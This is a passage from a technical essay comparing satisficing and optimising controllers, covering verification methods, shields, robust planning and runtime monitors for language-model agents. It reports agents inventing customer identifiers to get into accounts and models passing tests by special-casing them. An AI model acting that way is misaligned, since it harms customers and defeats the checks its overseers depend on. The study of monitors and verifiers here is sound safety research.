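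Solving the Bellman equation for this example, with no limit on the number of readings, shows how the optimiser's caution depends on the cost of a mistake:

| Cost of entering an occupied aisle | Lead of "empty" readings before it enters | Probability that the aisle is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deliveries | 2 | 98.8% |
| 50 deliveries | 3 | 99.9% |
| 800 deliveries | 4 | 99.98% |

At these prices, the optimiser is at least as cautious as the 99 percent rule once a mistake costs more than about 14 deliveries.

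The optimiser also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the loss from taking readings. Let L be the loss from entering an occupied aisle, D the loss from taking the other route and p the probability that the aisle is occupied. The optimiser enters only if p·L ≤ D, since otherwise the other route has the lower expected loss. This means p is at most D/L when it enters, so if L is at least 100 times D, it enters only when the probability that the aisle is clear is at least 99 percent.

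The guarantee weakens when the detour loses more deliveries. If the detour loses 20 deliveries and each reading uses up 1, an optimiser with L = 50 enters when it is 98.8 percent sure. The expected loss from entering is then 0.61 deliveries, so even a perfect reading would save less than it uses up. The 99 percent rule would still require another reading.

The rule can be wasteful, though. With a sensor that is right only 51 percent of the time, it requires "empty" readings to outnumber the others by 115, which takes 5,750 readings on average even if the aisle is empty. The optimiser would take the other route. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) proves that, for a class of problems, further observations eventually stop being worth the wait. In one example, the controller can ignore every observation after the eighth. A designer who uses a threshold has to add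 a separate rule for when to give up.

An optimiser also never has a reason to refuse a free reading, because it can always ignore the result. The agent in Barrington's revolver example, by contrast, did better by not looking. If the user wants information for its own sake, the designer can reward the optimiser for getting it. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for completing a task stated in terms of the controller's beliefs, so the optimiser maximises the probability of completing that task.

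*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (2016) combines the two approaches by maximising expected payoff among controllers that guarantee a minimum payoff on every run. In one example, the agent can't tell which of two states it is in, and a wrong guess earns nothing. After one uninformative observation, sensing is the only action that still guarantees the minimum, so the agent must sense again before it guesses, however likely it thinks one state is.

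## Checking a controller before and during operation

Synthesis produces a controller together with a proof that it meets its specification. But people write many controllers by hand, and others come out of training, so someone has to check them afterwards. Engineers use five main methods before a controller goes into operation:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
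| Model checking | a model, a controller and a formula | "yes", or a run that violates the formula | the number of states |
| Probabilistic model checking | the same, with transition probabilities | the probability that the formula holds | the number of states |
| Certificates | a model, a controller and a suitable function of the state | confirmation that the function meets certain inequalities, or a state where it doesn't | the number of continuous variables |
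| Statistical testing | a controller and a source of test cases | a bound on the failure rate, with a stated confidence | rare failures |
| Proof assistants | definitions, a theorem and a proof | acceptance or rejection of the proof | the effort of writing the proof |

### Model checking

A model checker explores everything a controller could do in a finite model. For an LTL formula, it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, combines it with the model and searches for a run of the model that the automaton accepts. Any such run is a concrete example of failure. If the search ends without finding one, the formula holds on every run of the model.

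Checking is easier than synthesis because the controller's moves are already known. Checking time grows in proportion to the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula, whereas synthesis time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Formulas are usually short, so the size of the model is the main obstacle. For example, ten robots that can each be in 50 places have about 10¹⁷ combinations of positions.

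For AI agents built on language models, Dantas and colleagues found that existing systems can verify plans of only 5 to 30 actions. Fixed workflows are much easier to verify, and the tool AgentProof checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. In a sample of 18 workflows, it found that 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent failed a human-approval policy. But most deployed agents choose each step as they run, so there is no complete graph to check in advance.

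### A risk limit on a four-state chain

When the model includes probabilities, fixing the controller turns it into a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with a known probability. Suppose the warehouse robot is always in one of four states: driving, waiting for a person to pass, finished with its delivery, or in violation because it has entered an occupied aisle. The last two states end the run. The other two have these transition probabilities:

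| From | To driving | To waiting | To delivered | To violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0 | 0.098 | 0.900 | 0.002 |
| Waiting | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.010 |

The user's limit on the risk of a violation is 0.005 per run. Let x be the probability of ever reaching a violation from "driving", and y the same probability from "waiting". Then

x = 0.002 + 0.098·y,

y = 0.010 + 0.490·x + 0.500·y.

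The second equation simplifies to y = 0.02 + 0.98·x. Substituting this into the first gives x = 0.00396/0.90396, or about 0.0044. A run starts with the robot driving, so the controller meets the limit. Probabilistic model checkers solve the same kind of equations for much larger chains.

The margin is small, though. If the chance of going straight from driving to a violation were 0.003 instead of 0.002, the total risk would be about 0.0055 and the controller would fail the check.

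### One bound or a bound on every alternative

The designer doesn't need the exact risk to show that the controller meets the limit. It is enough to give each state a number V that satisfies three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in the violation state.
- The average value of V after the next step is never higher than its current value.

In the example, V can be 0.005 for driving, 0.025 for waiting, 0 for delivered and 1 for violation. From driving, the average of V after one step is 0.098 · 0.025 + 0.002 · 1 = 0.00445, which is below 0.005. From waiting, it is 0.49 · 0.005 + 0.5 · 0.025 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.02495, which is below 0.025.

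The average of V across runs starts at 0.005 and can't rise. V is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every run that has reached a violation, so the chance of a violation is at most 0.005. Mathematicians call a function like V a supermartingale.

Proving that no other controller has a lower risk is harder, because it requires a bound on the risk of every alternative. For example, the robot might be able to back away from people instead of waiting. If backing away returns it to driving with probability 0.996 and causes a violation with probability 0.004, a controller that always backs away has a total risk of 0.0027. V still proves that the original controller meets the limit, but that controller is not the safest.

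A proof that a controller meets a threshold remains valid when someone discovers a new option, but a proof of optimality may not. The threshold proof uses only the probabilities for actions the controller takes. Proving optimality also requires information about the effects of actions the controller never takes, and the designer may have little data on those.

In a small finite model, the extra work is modest. If there are ten actions in each state, the designer has about ten times as many inequalities to check. The extra work is much greater for a language-model agent because its possible actions include running any program it can write, so nobody can list all the alternatives.

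A satisficer loses this advantage if no controller can meet its threshold. Proving that also requires a bound on every alternative.

The designer of an optimiser can also use the easier kind of proof to show that it meets constraints. If the optimiser behaved in the same way, the designer could use V to prove the same bound. The designer has to consider the alternatives only to prove that the controller is the best.

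### Certificates for continuous systems

The function V is an example of a certificate, an object that may be hard to find but is easy to check. Certificates are especially useful for systems with continuous variables, such as position and speed, because these have infinitely many states. There are three common kinds:

- A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles at its target, as it did for the satisficing controllers described earlier.
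- A barrier function is positive or zero at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. If the controller never lets it fall below zero, the system stays safe.
- A supermartingale bounds the probability of a failure when chance affects the system. A variant called a reach-avoid supermartingale also bounds the probability of reaching a goal safely.

Engineers often can't write a suitable function by hand for a complicated system, but they can train a neural network to act as one. A checker then looks for a state where the network breaks one of the required inequalities. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data and try again. Ammann sees these neural certificates as a promising way to verify systems like a power grid controlled by a neural network, where it may not be possible to write a proof as a formula. The guarantee depends only on the final check, so unreliable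 training doesn't weaken it.

That check has to cover every state, not just a sample. One method divides the possible states into small boxes and bounds the function's values over each box. Dividing each variable's range into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes for two variables and a trillion for six. If the search for a certificate fails, the controller may still be safe.

### Statistical testing

A tester can run the controller many times and count the violations. If the risk of a violation were above 0.005 per run, the chance of 598 independent runs without one would be less than 5 percent. A tester who sees 598 clean runs can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the risk is at most 0.005 per run.

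The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the controller, so this method works for neural networks that are too large for the others. But testing for rare failures takes many runs. Showing that the risk of failure is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the tests, so successful runs on quiet nights are weak evidence about safety on busy afternoons.

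Testers can also estimate a Markov chain from recorded runs and then apply a model checker to it. Wang and Wei (2025) did this in *ProbGuard* for a simulated household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. In one of their four-state chains, 184 recorded steps began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of those steps, so they estimated the probability as 16.85 percent. They also added one to the count of every physically possible transition so that those missing from the records would not have a probability of zero.

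They calculated that 185 to 1,016 runs would be enough to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence. Their experiments used only 30 runs per task, so this guarantee doesn't cover the chains they tested.

An error of 0.1 would also be far too large for the warehouse, where the limit is 0.005. By a standard bound, estimating a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs. For δ = 0.05, this is 185 runs when ε = 0.1 and about 1.8 million when ε = 0.001.

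### AI and the cost of proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The user supplies definitions, a theorem and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A single proof by induction can cover any number of robots, or infinitely many positions, so the kernel doesn't have to check each state of a system separately.

In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle has been the effort of writing the proofs, which Ammann notes has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

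AI is reducing this effort, and ARIA changed its Safeguarded AI programme as a result. The programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use its verification tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why ARIA had stopped selecting that team. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon appear anyway. ARIA would instead extend its tools from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control.

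Ammann's thesis of May 2026 reports that the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building these tools. The programme's original political aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

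Proof checkers may also help to train AI. A model can learn to pass software tests without solving the underlying problem, for example by writing special code for the test cases. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker's kernel is much harder to cheat because it accepts only a proof that covers every case.

AI-written proofs have become very large. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the AI model Claude. The first version ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. But Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independently written kernel accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

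Formal proofs are usually much longer than proofs written for people. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, calls the ratio of the two lengths the "de Bruijn factor" and suggests that a high ratio explains why computer scientists have formalised few of their theorems. The extra length matters less when AI writes the proof and a computer checks it. Shared libraries reduce the work further. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that researchers can reuse any definition or intermediate result that someone has already formalised.

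### What a reader of the proof still has to trust

When Lean's users declared the proof of the Riemann hypothesis correct, nobody had yet understood it, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news report. They didn't need to understand it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for confidence:

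- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Computers can do almost all of this, but people have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adapted it to make the proof easier. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes what it is supposed to show.

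A proof about a controller needs the same checks, but more of it depends on human judgement. "Occupied aisle" has no standard definition that experts have already examined, and the user's formula may contain any of the translation errors described earlier. The proof also depends on a model of the warehouse. A kernel can confirm that the numbers for V satisfy their inequalities, but not that the chance of going straight from driving to a violation is really 0.002. If the chance is 0.003, the average of V after a step from "driving" is 0.00545, which is above 0.005, so the certificate doesn't hold for the real robot even though the proof contains no mistake.

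Someone also has to confirm that the proof applies to the controller in use. Ammann lists this as an open problem when one organisation gives a verified component to another, because the recipient, such as a regulator or another company, needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system it received.

An untrusted AI system can safely write the proof, since the kernel will reject errors. But if it also writes the specification, people have to check that specification as carefully as if there were no proof.

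### Shields

Some controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. A designer can still enforce a constraint by putting a smaller, verified component between the controller and the world. This component, called a shield, checks each action the controller proposes and replaces it if necessary.

The designer computes a shield in the same way as a winning region in synthesis. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall along a corridor divided into cells. At each step, it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and it then moves forward by that number of cells. At speed 3, braking as hard as possible takes it forward by two more cells, then one, then none. It therefore needs at least three free cells ahead. The same calculation for other speeds gives the whole winning region:

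| Current speed | Free cells needed ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 |

Suppose the robot is moving at speed 2 with four free cells ahead, and the controller proposes speeding up to 3. The robot wouldn't hit the wall on this step, but it would then be at speed 3 with one free cell left, and a crash would be unavoidable. The shield replaces the action with one that keeps the robot in the winning region, such as staying at speed 2. A check that looked only for an immediate collision would have allowed the robot to speed up.

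As in synthesis, a robot that starts in the winning region can always stay there, so the constraint holds whatever the controller proposes. If people can enter the corridor, the shield also has to account for every move they might make.

The shield's model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In this example, it needs the robot's speed and distance from the wall, but not its delivery schedule or the inner workings of its neural network. Ammann describes a similar arrangement, in which engineers certify the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

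The guarantee holds only if the shield has accurate information about the current state and a correct model of everything that could happen next. It also covers only the constraint, so a controller that keeps proposing forbidden actions may have them replaced with safe ones all day and never deliver anything.

### Barrier-function filters

For continuous systems, a barrier function can serve the same purpose as a winning region. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person who is standing still. Let d be the distance between them in metres and u the speed at which the robot approaches, in metres per second. The function h = d − 1 is zero at the limit and positive when the robot is farther away.

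A filter can require that h never shrink faster than the rate 0.5·h. The value of h falls at the rate u, so this means

u ≤ 0.5·(d − 1).

If the controller asks for 1.5 metres per second, the filter has the following effect:

| Distance | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

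The filter leaves a safe action unchanged and alters an unsafe one as little as possible. Under this rule, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−0.5t), which never reaches zero, so the robot can approach the 1-metre limit but never cross it. With several controls, such as speed and steering, the filter must find the permitted combination closest to the controller's output.

The proof assumes that the person stands still and that the robot's speed changes immediately. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, a robot that starts 3 metres away crosses the limit after about 2.2 seconds, although the filter follows its rule exactly. If the filter is given the person's speed, it can subtract that from the permitted speed, but at a distance of 1 metre the robot then has to reverse at 0.5 metres per second, and if it can't reverse that fast, no action satisfies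 the rule.

### Enforcement for language-model agents

Shields and barrier filters are harder to apply to agents that use language models. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shield requires knowledge of how actions affect safety in its environment, which designers of such agents usually lack. The paper also argues that one kind of check is not enough, because the relevant information arrives at different times.

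In one example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. Before the robot sets out, a first check can reject a plan that would take it through a bathroom with its camera on. Once the robot has sensor data, a second check can block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a third check can control its speed and distance from people. If each check fails at most 1 percent of the time, all three succeed at least 97 percent of the time, even if their failures are related.

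A single program could carry out all three checks at the right times. Bensalem and colleagues would count this as the same architecture inside one component, so their argument is about when to check, not how many components to use.

Two experiments in the review by Dantas and colleagues measured how enforcement affects task completion. One is the household study by Wang and Wei, which used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Their monitor uses the learned Markov chain to estimate the probability that the robot will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ. In the warehouse chain, for example, the probability is 0.996 while the robot is driving and 0.976 while it is waiting, so a monitor with θ = 0.98 would intervene when the robot started to wait.

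Wang and Wei tried two kinds of intervention. The monitor either stopped the task or added a warning to the model's prompt and let it reconsider:

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

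Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent. The 80.4 percent task completion given in the review is a share of the original completion rate; the robot actually completed 47.74 percent of its tasks. Stopping the robot at the same threshold was safer but prevented most of the useful work. Warnings did better on both measures than stopping at θ = 0.5, but they guarantee nothing because the model can ignore them.

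High thresholds can also cause many false alarms. In a driving simulator, the same method warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at θ = 0.3, with no false alarms. At θ = 0.7 it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but also raised an alarm on every safe drive in the test.

The other experiment, in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It tested customer-service agents on simulated airline and retail tasks. The agents used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from 2025, or GLM-4-9B, a smaller one from 2024. Another copy of the same model acted as a verifier. It read the company's rules and could reject an action up to three times, after which the system carried out the last proposal anyway.

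In the retail tasks, the verifier for GPT-OSS-20B blocked 94 percent of the actions that it should have blocked, by the researchers' count. Yet in every setting with this verifier, fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended both successfully and without a violation:

| Model and tasks | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, with verifier | Unsafe success, no verifier | Unsafe success, with verifier |
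|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

In the table, safe success was close to zero without a verifier and never fell when the researchers added one. This doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' conclusion that enforcement reduces safe success because agents look for other unsafe routes when the system blocks them. Blocking bad actions did, however, rarely make these agents find good ones, and the agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as those without.

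Most violations in the retail tasks involved invented information. In one case without a verifier, a customer didn't want to give any personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated system gave it access to an account. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. This is hard to reconcile with a 94 percent blocking rate unless the verifier failed to recognise most of the inventions as violations.

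Sah and colleagues suggest replacing this part of the verifier with an ordinary program that accepts an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier result from the company's systems. This rule is easy to state and check, and it resembles the earlier requirement that a controller act only on what it knows. However, it would help the agent complete the task only if the agent responded to a rejection by asking the customer for the missing details. One airline agent did this when the verifier stopped it from changing a flight before it had confirmed the passenger's identity.

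Agent-C shows that enforcement doesn't have to reduce task completion. It checks constraints while the language model is writing its next action and steers the model towards an action that satisfies them. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7 to 100 percent on retail and airline tasks, and its task performance score from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. They rate the evidence for all these systems as very uncertain because it comes from one or two studies in narrow settings. The models in these experiments are also now at least a year old.

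## Guarantees when the world model is wrong or must be learned

A small error in the world model can invalidate a guarantee, as it did in the four-state chain for the warehouse robot. Designers rarely know transition probabilities exactly, but they can keep a guarantee if they know how large the errors might be and leave a safety margin large enough to cover them.

### How errors in the model add up

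Let ε be the largest error in the model's predictions for a single step. This means that for any state, any action and any set of next states, the model's probability is within ε of the true one. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If V is a controller's true value and V̂ is its value in the model, then

|V̂ − V| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

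This is because a controller's value in any state lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a wrong prediction at one step changes the total by at most γε/(1 − γ). Over a whole run, the discounted errors add up to at most γε/(1 − γ)².

The bound grows quickly as the controller looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100, and an ε of 1 percent gives a bound of 99, which is almost uninformative. The actual gap between the model's value and the true value can also be large. For example, if the robot earns 1 at every step forever in the model, but the real robot has a 1 percent chance of breaking down for good after each step, the model's value is 100 and the true value is about 50.

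The bound is tighter for the risk of a violation, because a probability can't exceed 1. The error in the risk is at most ε times the expected number of steps in a run, which the designer can calculate from the model. In the four-state chain, a run lasts 1.32 steps on average, and the calculated risk of 0.00438 is 0.00062 below the limit, so the guarantee holds for any model error up to 0.00062/1.32, or about 0.00047. To estimate a probability near 0.002 that closely with 95 percent confidence, the designer needs records of about 35,000 steps that began with the robot driving.

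Both designs can use these bounds. Let Δ be the largest possible error in any controller's estimated value. If a satisficer accepts only controllers whose estimated value is at least the threshold plus Δ, the true value of its choice meets the threshold. An optimiser's choice is within 2Δ of the best, because the estimate may be too high by Δ for the chosen controller and too low by Δ for the best one. Here too, only the optimiser's guarantee depends on the controllers it rejected.

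Neither bound guarantees that a constraint will hold on every run. If the model assigns zero probability to a collision whose true probability is one in a million, ε can be tiny and the guarantee is still false. A hard guarantee requires knowing which events are possible, but not how likely they are.

### Why the chosen controller tends to disappoint

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety problems in learned models, describes how errors accumulate as a model predicts further ahead, and how optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. The second problem arises even if the estimates are right on average.

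Suppose that 1,000 policies all have a true value of 0, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 on average, so an optimiser will expect 3.2 and get 0. A satisficer that picks at random among the policies above its threshold is usually misled less:

| How the agent chooses | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
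| Highest estimate | 3.24 |
| At random, among estimates above 0 | 0.80 |
| At random, among estimates above 1 | 1.53 |
| At random, among estimates above 2 | 2.37 |
| At random, among estimates above 3 | 3.28 |

With a threshold of 3, the satisficer finds no acceptable policy about a quarter of the time, and when it does find one, its estimate is as far off as the optimiser's. Lowering the threshold to 1 doesn't restore the satisficer's guarantee, because no policy has a true value above 1, so the satisficer is always wrong when it accepts a policy as meeting that threshold. The optimiser's estimate is further from the true value, but the policy it chooses is still as good as any other.

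The optimiser does worse when some policies are harder to evaluate than others. Suppose that 500 well-tested policies have a true value of 1 and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while 500 untested ones have a true value of 0 and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate almost always belongs to an untested policy, so the optimiser gets 0. With a threshold of 0.8, about 489 well-tested policies and 106 untested ones pass, and a satisficer that picks randomly among them chooses a well-tested policy 82 percent of the time. But if the user raises the threshold to 1.5, only untested policies pass and the satisficer also gets 0.

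A designer who knows how true values and errors are distributed can have the optimiser correct its estimates. If both have mean zero and standard deviation 1, for example, the optimiser should halve every estimate. The true value of its chosen option then matches the corrected estimate on average. The problem therefore comes from using noisy estimates without correcting them, though in practice the designer may not know the distributions.

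A designer can also test either kind of controller on new data after choosing it. The resulting estimate is unbiased because the new data played no part in the choice. But the bias returns if the designer keeps testing controllers until one passes. If a test wrongly passes a bad controller 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 bad controllers passes is 64 percent when the tests are independent.

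### Planning for the worst model

A robust MDP replaces the single estimate of each transition probability with a set of possible ones. The controller then maximises its value under the worst member of the set:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · min Σₛ′ P(s′) · V(s′) ],

where the minimum is over every distribution P in the set for state s and action a. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses sets that contain every distribution within a distance ρ of the estimate. If the true probabilities lie in these sets, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value. A robust optimiser with a worst-case value of 7 therefore also guarantees a threshold of 7.

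Ignoring model error can greatly reduce long-run reward. In three small examples, *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares robust controllers with controllers that are optimal for the estimated model. Under the worst transitions in the uncertainty set, the non-robust controllers averaged rewards of −2, −1 and 0.1 per step, while the best possible worst-case averages were 0, −0.075 and 0.4.

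Robust planning can also be too cautious. Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Satisficing MDPs* that solving a robust MDP is NP-hard in general, so researchers usually assume that the errors for different states and actions are independent. The worst case then combines the worst error in every state, even if no single cause could produce them all. The designer must also choose the size of the uncertainty sets, and there is no guarantee if the true model lies outside them.

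### Tolerating as much error as possible

Robust satisficing starts with a target and looks for the option that can tolerate the most error while still meeting it. Suppose that a fast plan has an estimated value of 10 and loses 3 for each unit of error in the model, while a steady plan has an estimated value of 8 and loses 0.5 per unit:

| Plan | Estimate | Loss per unit of error | Tolerance with a target of 7 | Tolerance with a target of 9 |
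|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 | 1 | ⅓ |
| Steady | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | none, since it misses the target anyway |

With a target of 7, the steady plan is better because it tolerates twice as much error as the fast plan. Only the fast plan can reach a target of 9. The choice switches at a target of 7.6, where both plans tolerate an error of up to 0.8.

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) argues that robust satisficing is the right standard when nobody can assign meaningful probabilities. In one example, a student interested in field biology is choosing between Brown and Swarthmore. If Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose a biologist and still be acceptable. The student can see this without estimating how likely anyone is to leave.

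Simon recommended satisficing because people have limited time and computing power. Schwartz and colleagues base their case on missing information, which more computing power can't supply. If they are right, their argument applies equally to people and powerful computers.

Critics object that info-gap decision theory, a theory of robustness, is worst-case optimisation in another form. Sniedovich (2011) proves that it is in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*. He defines a game in which the decision-maker chooses an option and an error size α, and an opponent then chooses the worst error up to that size. The payoff is α if the option still meets the target and minus infinity if it doesn't. Maximising the worst-case payoff is therefore the same as maximising the tolerated error.

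If errors can be as large as 2, the fast plan's worst-case value is 4 and the steady plan's is 7, so a worst-case optimiser also chooses the steady plan. The same holds in general because, at the largest error the winning option tolerates, its worst-case value still meets the target, and no other option's worst-case value can exceed the target.

Schwartz and colleagues call worst-case planning "a kind of cousin" of their method but say the two differ, partly because people sometimes can't specify the worst outcome. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but the methods still need different inputs from the user. A worst-case optimiser needs a limit on the model's error, whereas a robust satisficer needs a target. A warehouse manager probably knows how many deliveries the customers expect but may not know how wrong the model is.

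A more serious weakness is that info-gap theory measures tolerance outwards from the estimate. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* therefore argues that it has a "local orientation" and can't deal with severe uncertainty. Suppose the designer estimates that 10 people an hour walk through the aisles. Plan X misses the target only if the true number is between 12 and 15, because the warehouse opens a second aisle when more people come. Plan Y misses the target at any number above 13. Plan Y tolerates a larger error, so it ranks higher under info-gap theory, but only plan X would work at 20, 30 or 40 people an hour.

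### Whether robustness hides a probability

*Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, examines a related method, Robust Decision Making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy. The method simulates each policy in many possible futures and favours policies that do reasonably well in most of them. The paper sets info-gap theory aside.

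To say that one policy succeeds in "more" futures than another, analysts must count or measure futures. That looks much like giving them probabilities, which the method was supposed to avoid. Analysts can compare sets of probability distributions instead, but a measure over distributions may itself be a probability. If so, averaging the distributions, using it as the weighting, gives a single probability for every event, as Savage pointed out.

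Mogensen and Thorstad reply that if the evidence doesn't support any single distribution as the correct one, a measure over distributions can't be the probability that each is correct. They are unsure how persuasive this is. The reply also doesn't help when analysts count futures rather than distributions, because exactly one future will happen.

Info-gap theory avoids this problem by measuring distance instead of counting, but distances need units. Suppose the fast plan is sensitive only to errors about the number of people, and the steady plan only to errors about battery life. To compare their tolerances, the designer has to decide how many people an hour are equivalent to a minute of battery life, and a different answer could reverse the choice of plan.

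Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust decision-maker should satisfice rather than choose the policy that is best in the most futures. Their answer comes from voting theory. Suppose that 60 percent of voters favour a climate policy combining a tax with a subsidy, and 40 percent favour a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax alone wins. With approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so supporters of the combined policy can vote for both versions.

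Under a satisficing rule with a fixed threshold, adding a variant of one policy doesn't change whether another policy is acceptable. This is useful for controllers, because a designer can divide them into almost any number of variants. But the argument requires an absolute threshold, and Robust Decision Making usually compares each policy with the best available one. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that some other voting method, with no threshold, might be better still.

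### Experiments with robust satisficing

*Robust Satisficing MDPs* applies the idea to controllers. It starts from the linear programme for MDPs, in which a controller can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. If the transition probabilities are wrong, the planned frequencies no longer match the arrivals. Ruan and colleagues allow a mismatch in each state s of at most kₛ times the distance between the true and estimated probabilities. They minimise K, the sum of the kₛ values, while requiring an estimated return of at least τ.

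Weighting each mismatch by the value of its state shows what this achieves:

true return ≥ τ − K · V_max · (distance between the true and estimated probabilities),

where V_max is the highest value that any state could have. The guarantee has no boundary beyond which it disappears, but it weakens in proportion to the error. A lower target allows a smaller K and so gives more protection. If τ equals the best estimated return, the method gives the ordinary optimal controller, and if τ is any higher, no solution exists.

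Ruan and colleagues tested the method on "river swim", a standard problem in which an agent can stay downstream for a small reward or struggle upstream for a larger one. They computed each controller from one set of transition probabilities and tested it on 1,000 distorted versions. Adding the predicted return to the median difference that they report gives the median return the controller actually earned:

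| Method | Setting | Predicted return | Median actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | – | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust satisficing | target at 90% of the optimum | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Robust satisficing | target at 80% of the optimum | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Robust MDP | set radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust MDP | set radius 0.6 | 27.2 | 54.2 |

The ordinary controller's promised return was higher than what it usually earned, and the robust MDPs' promised returns were far lower than what they earned. Robust satisficing's promised returns were the most useful, but its median actual returns were slightly lower than those of the other methods.

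In a separate test, Ruan and colleagues estimated the model from small samples and measured performance over 5,000 runs. They ran each method with the two settings that had done best in cross-validation. In most cases, robust satisficing performed better both on average and in unlucky runs.

The method used to be slow. A commercial solver took more than nine minutes on a problem with 17 states and 17 actions, compared with about nine seconds for a robust MDP. The fastest algorithm Ruan and colleagues designed for the problem took under three seconds.

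### Learning which option is good enough

Often the designer has no model, and the controller has to learn by trying things. The simplest version is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown average reward μ. After T choices a₁, …, a_T, its regret against the best option, whose average is μ*, is

Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)),

and its regret against a threshold S, or satisficing regret, is

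Σₜ max(0, S − μ(aₜ)).

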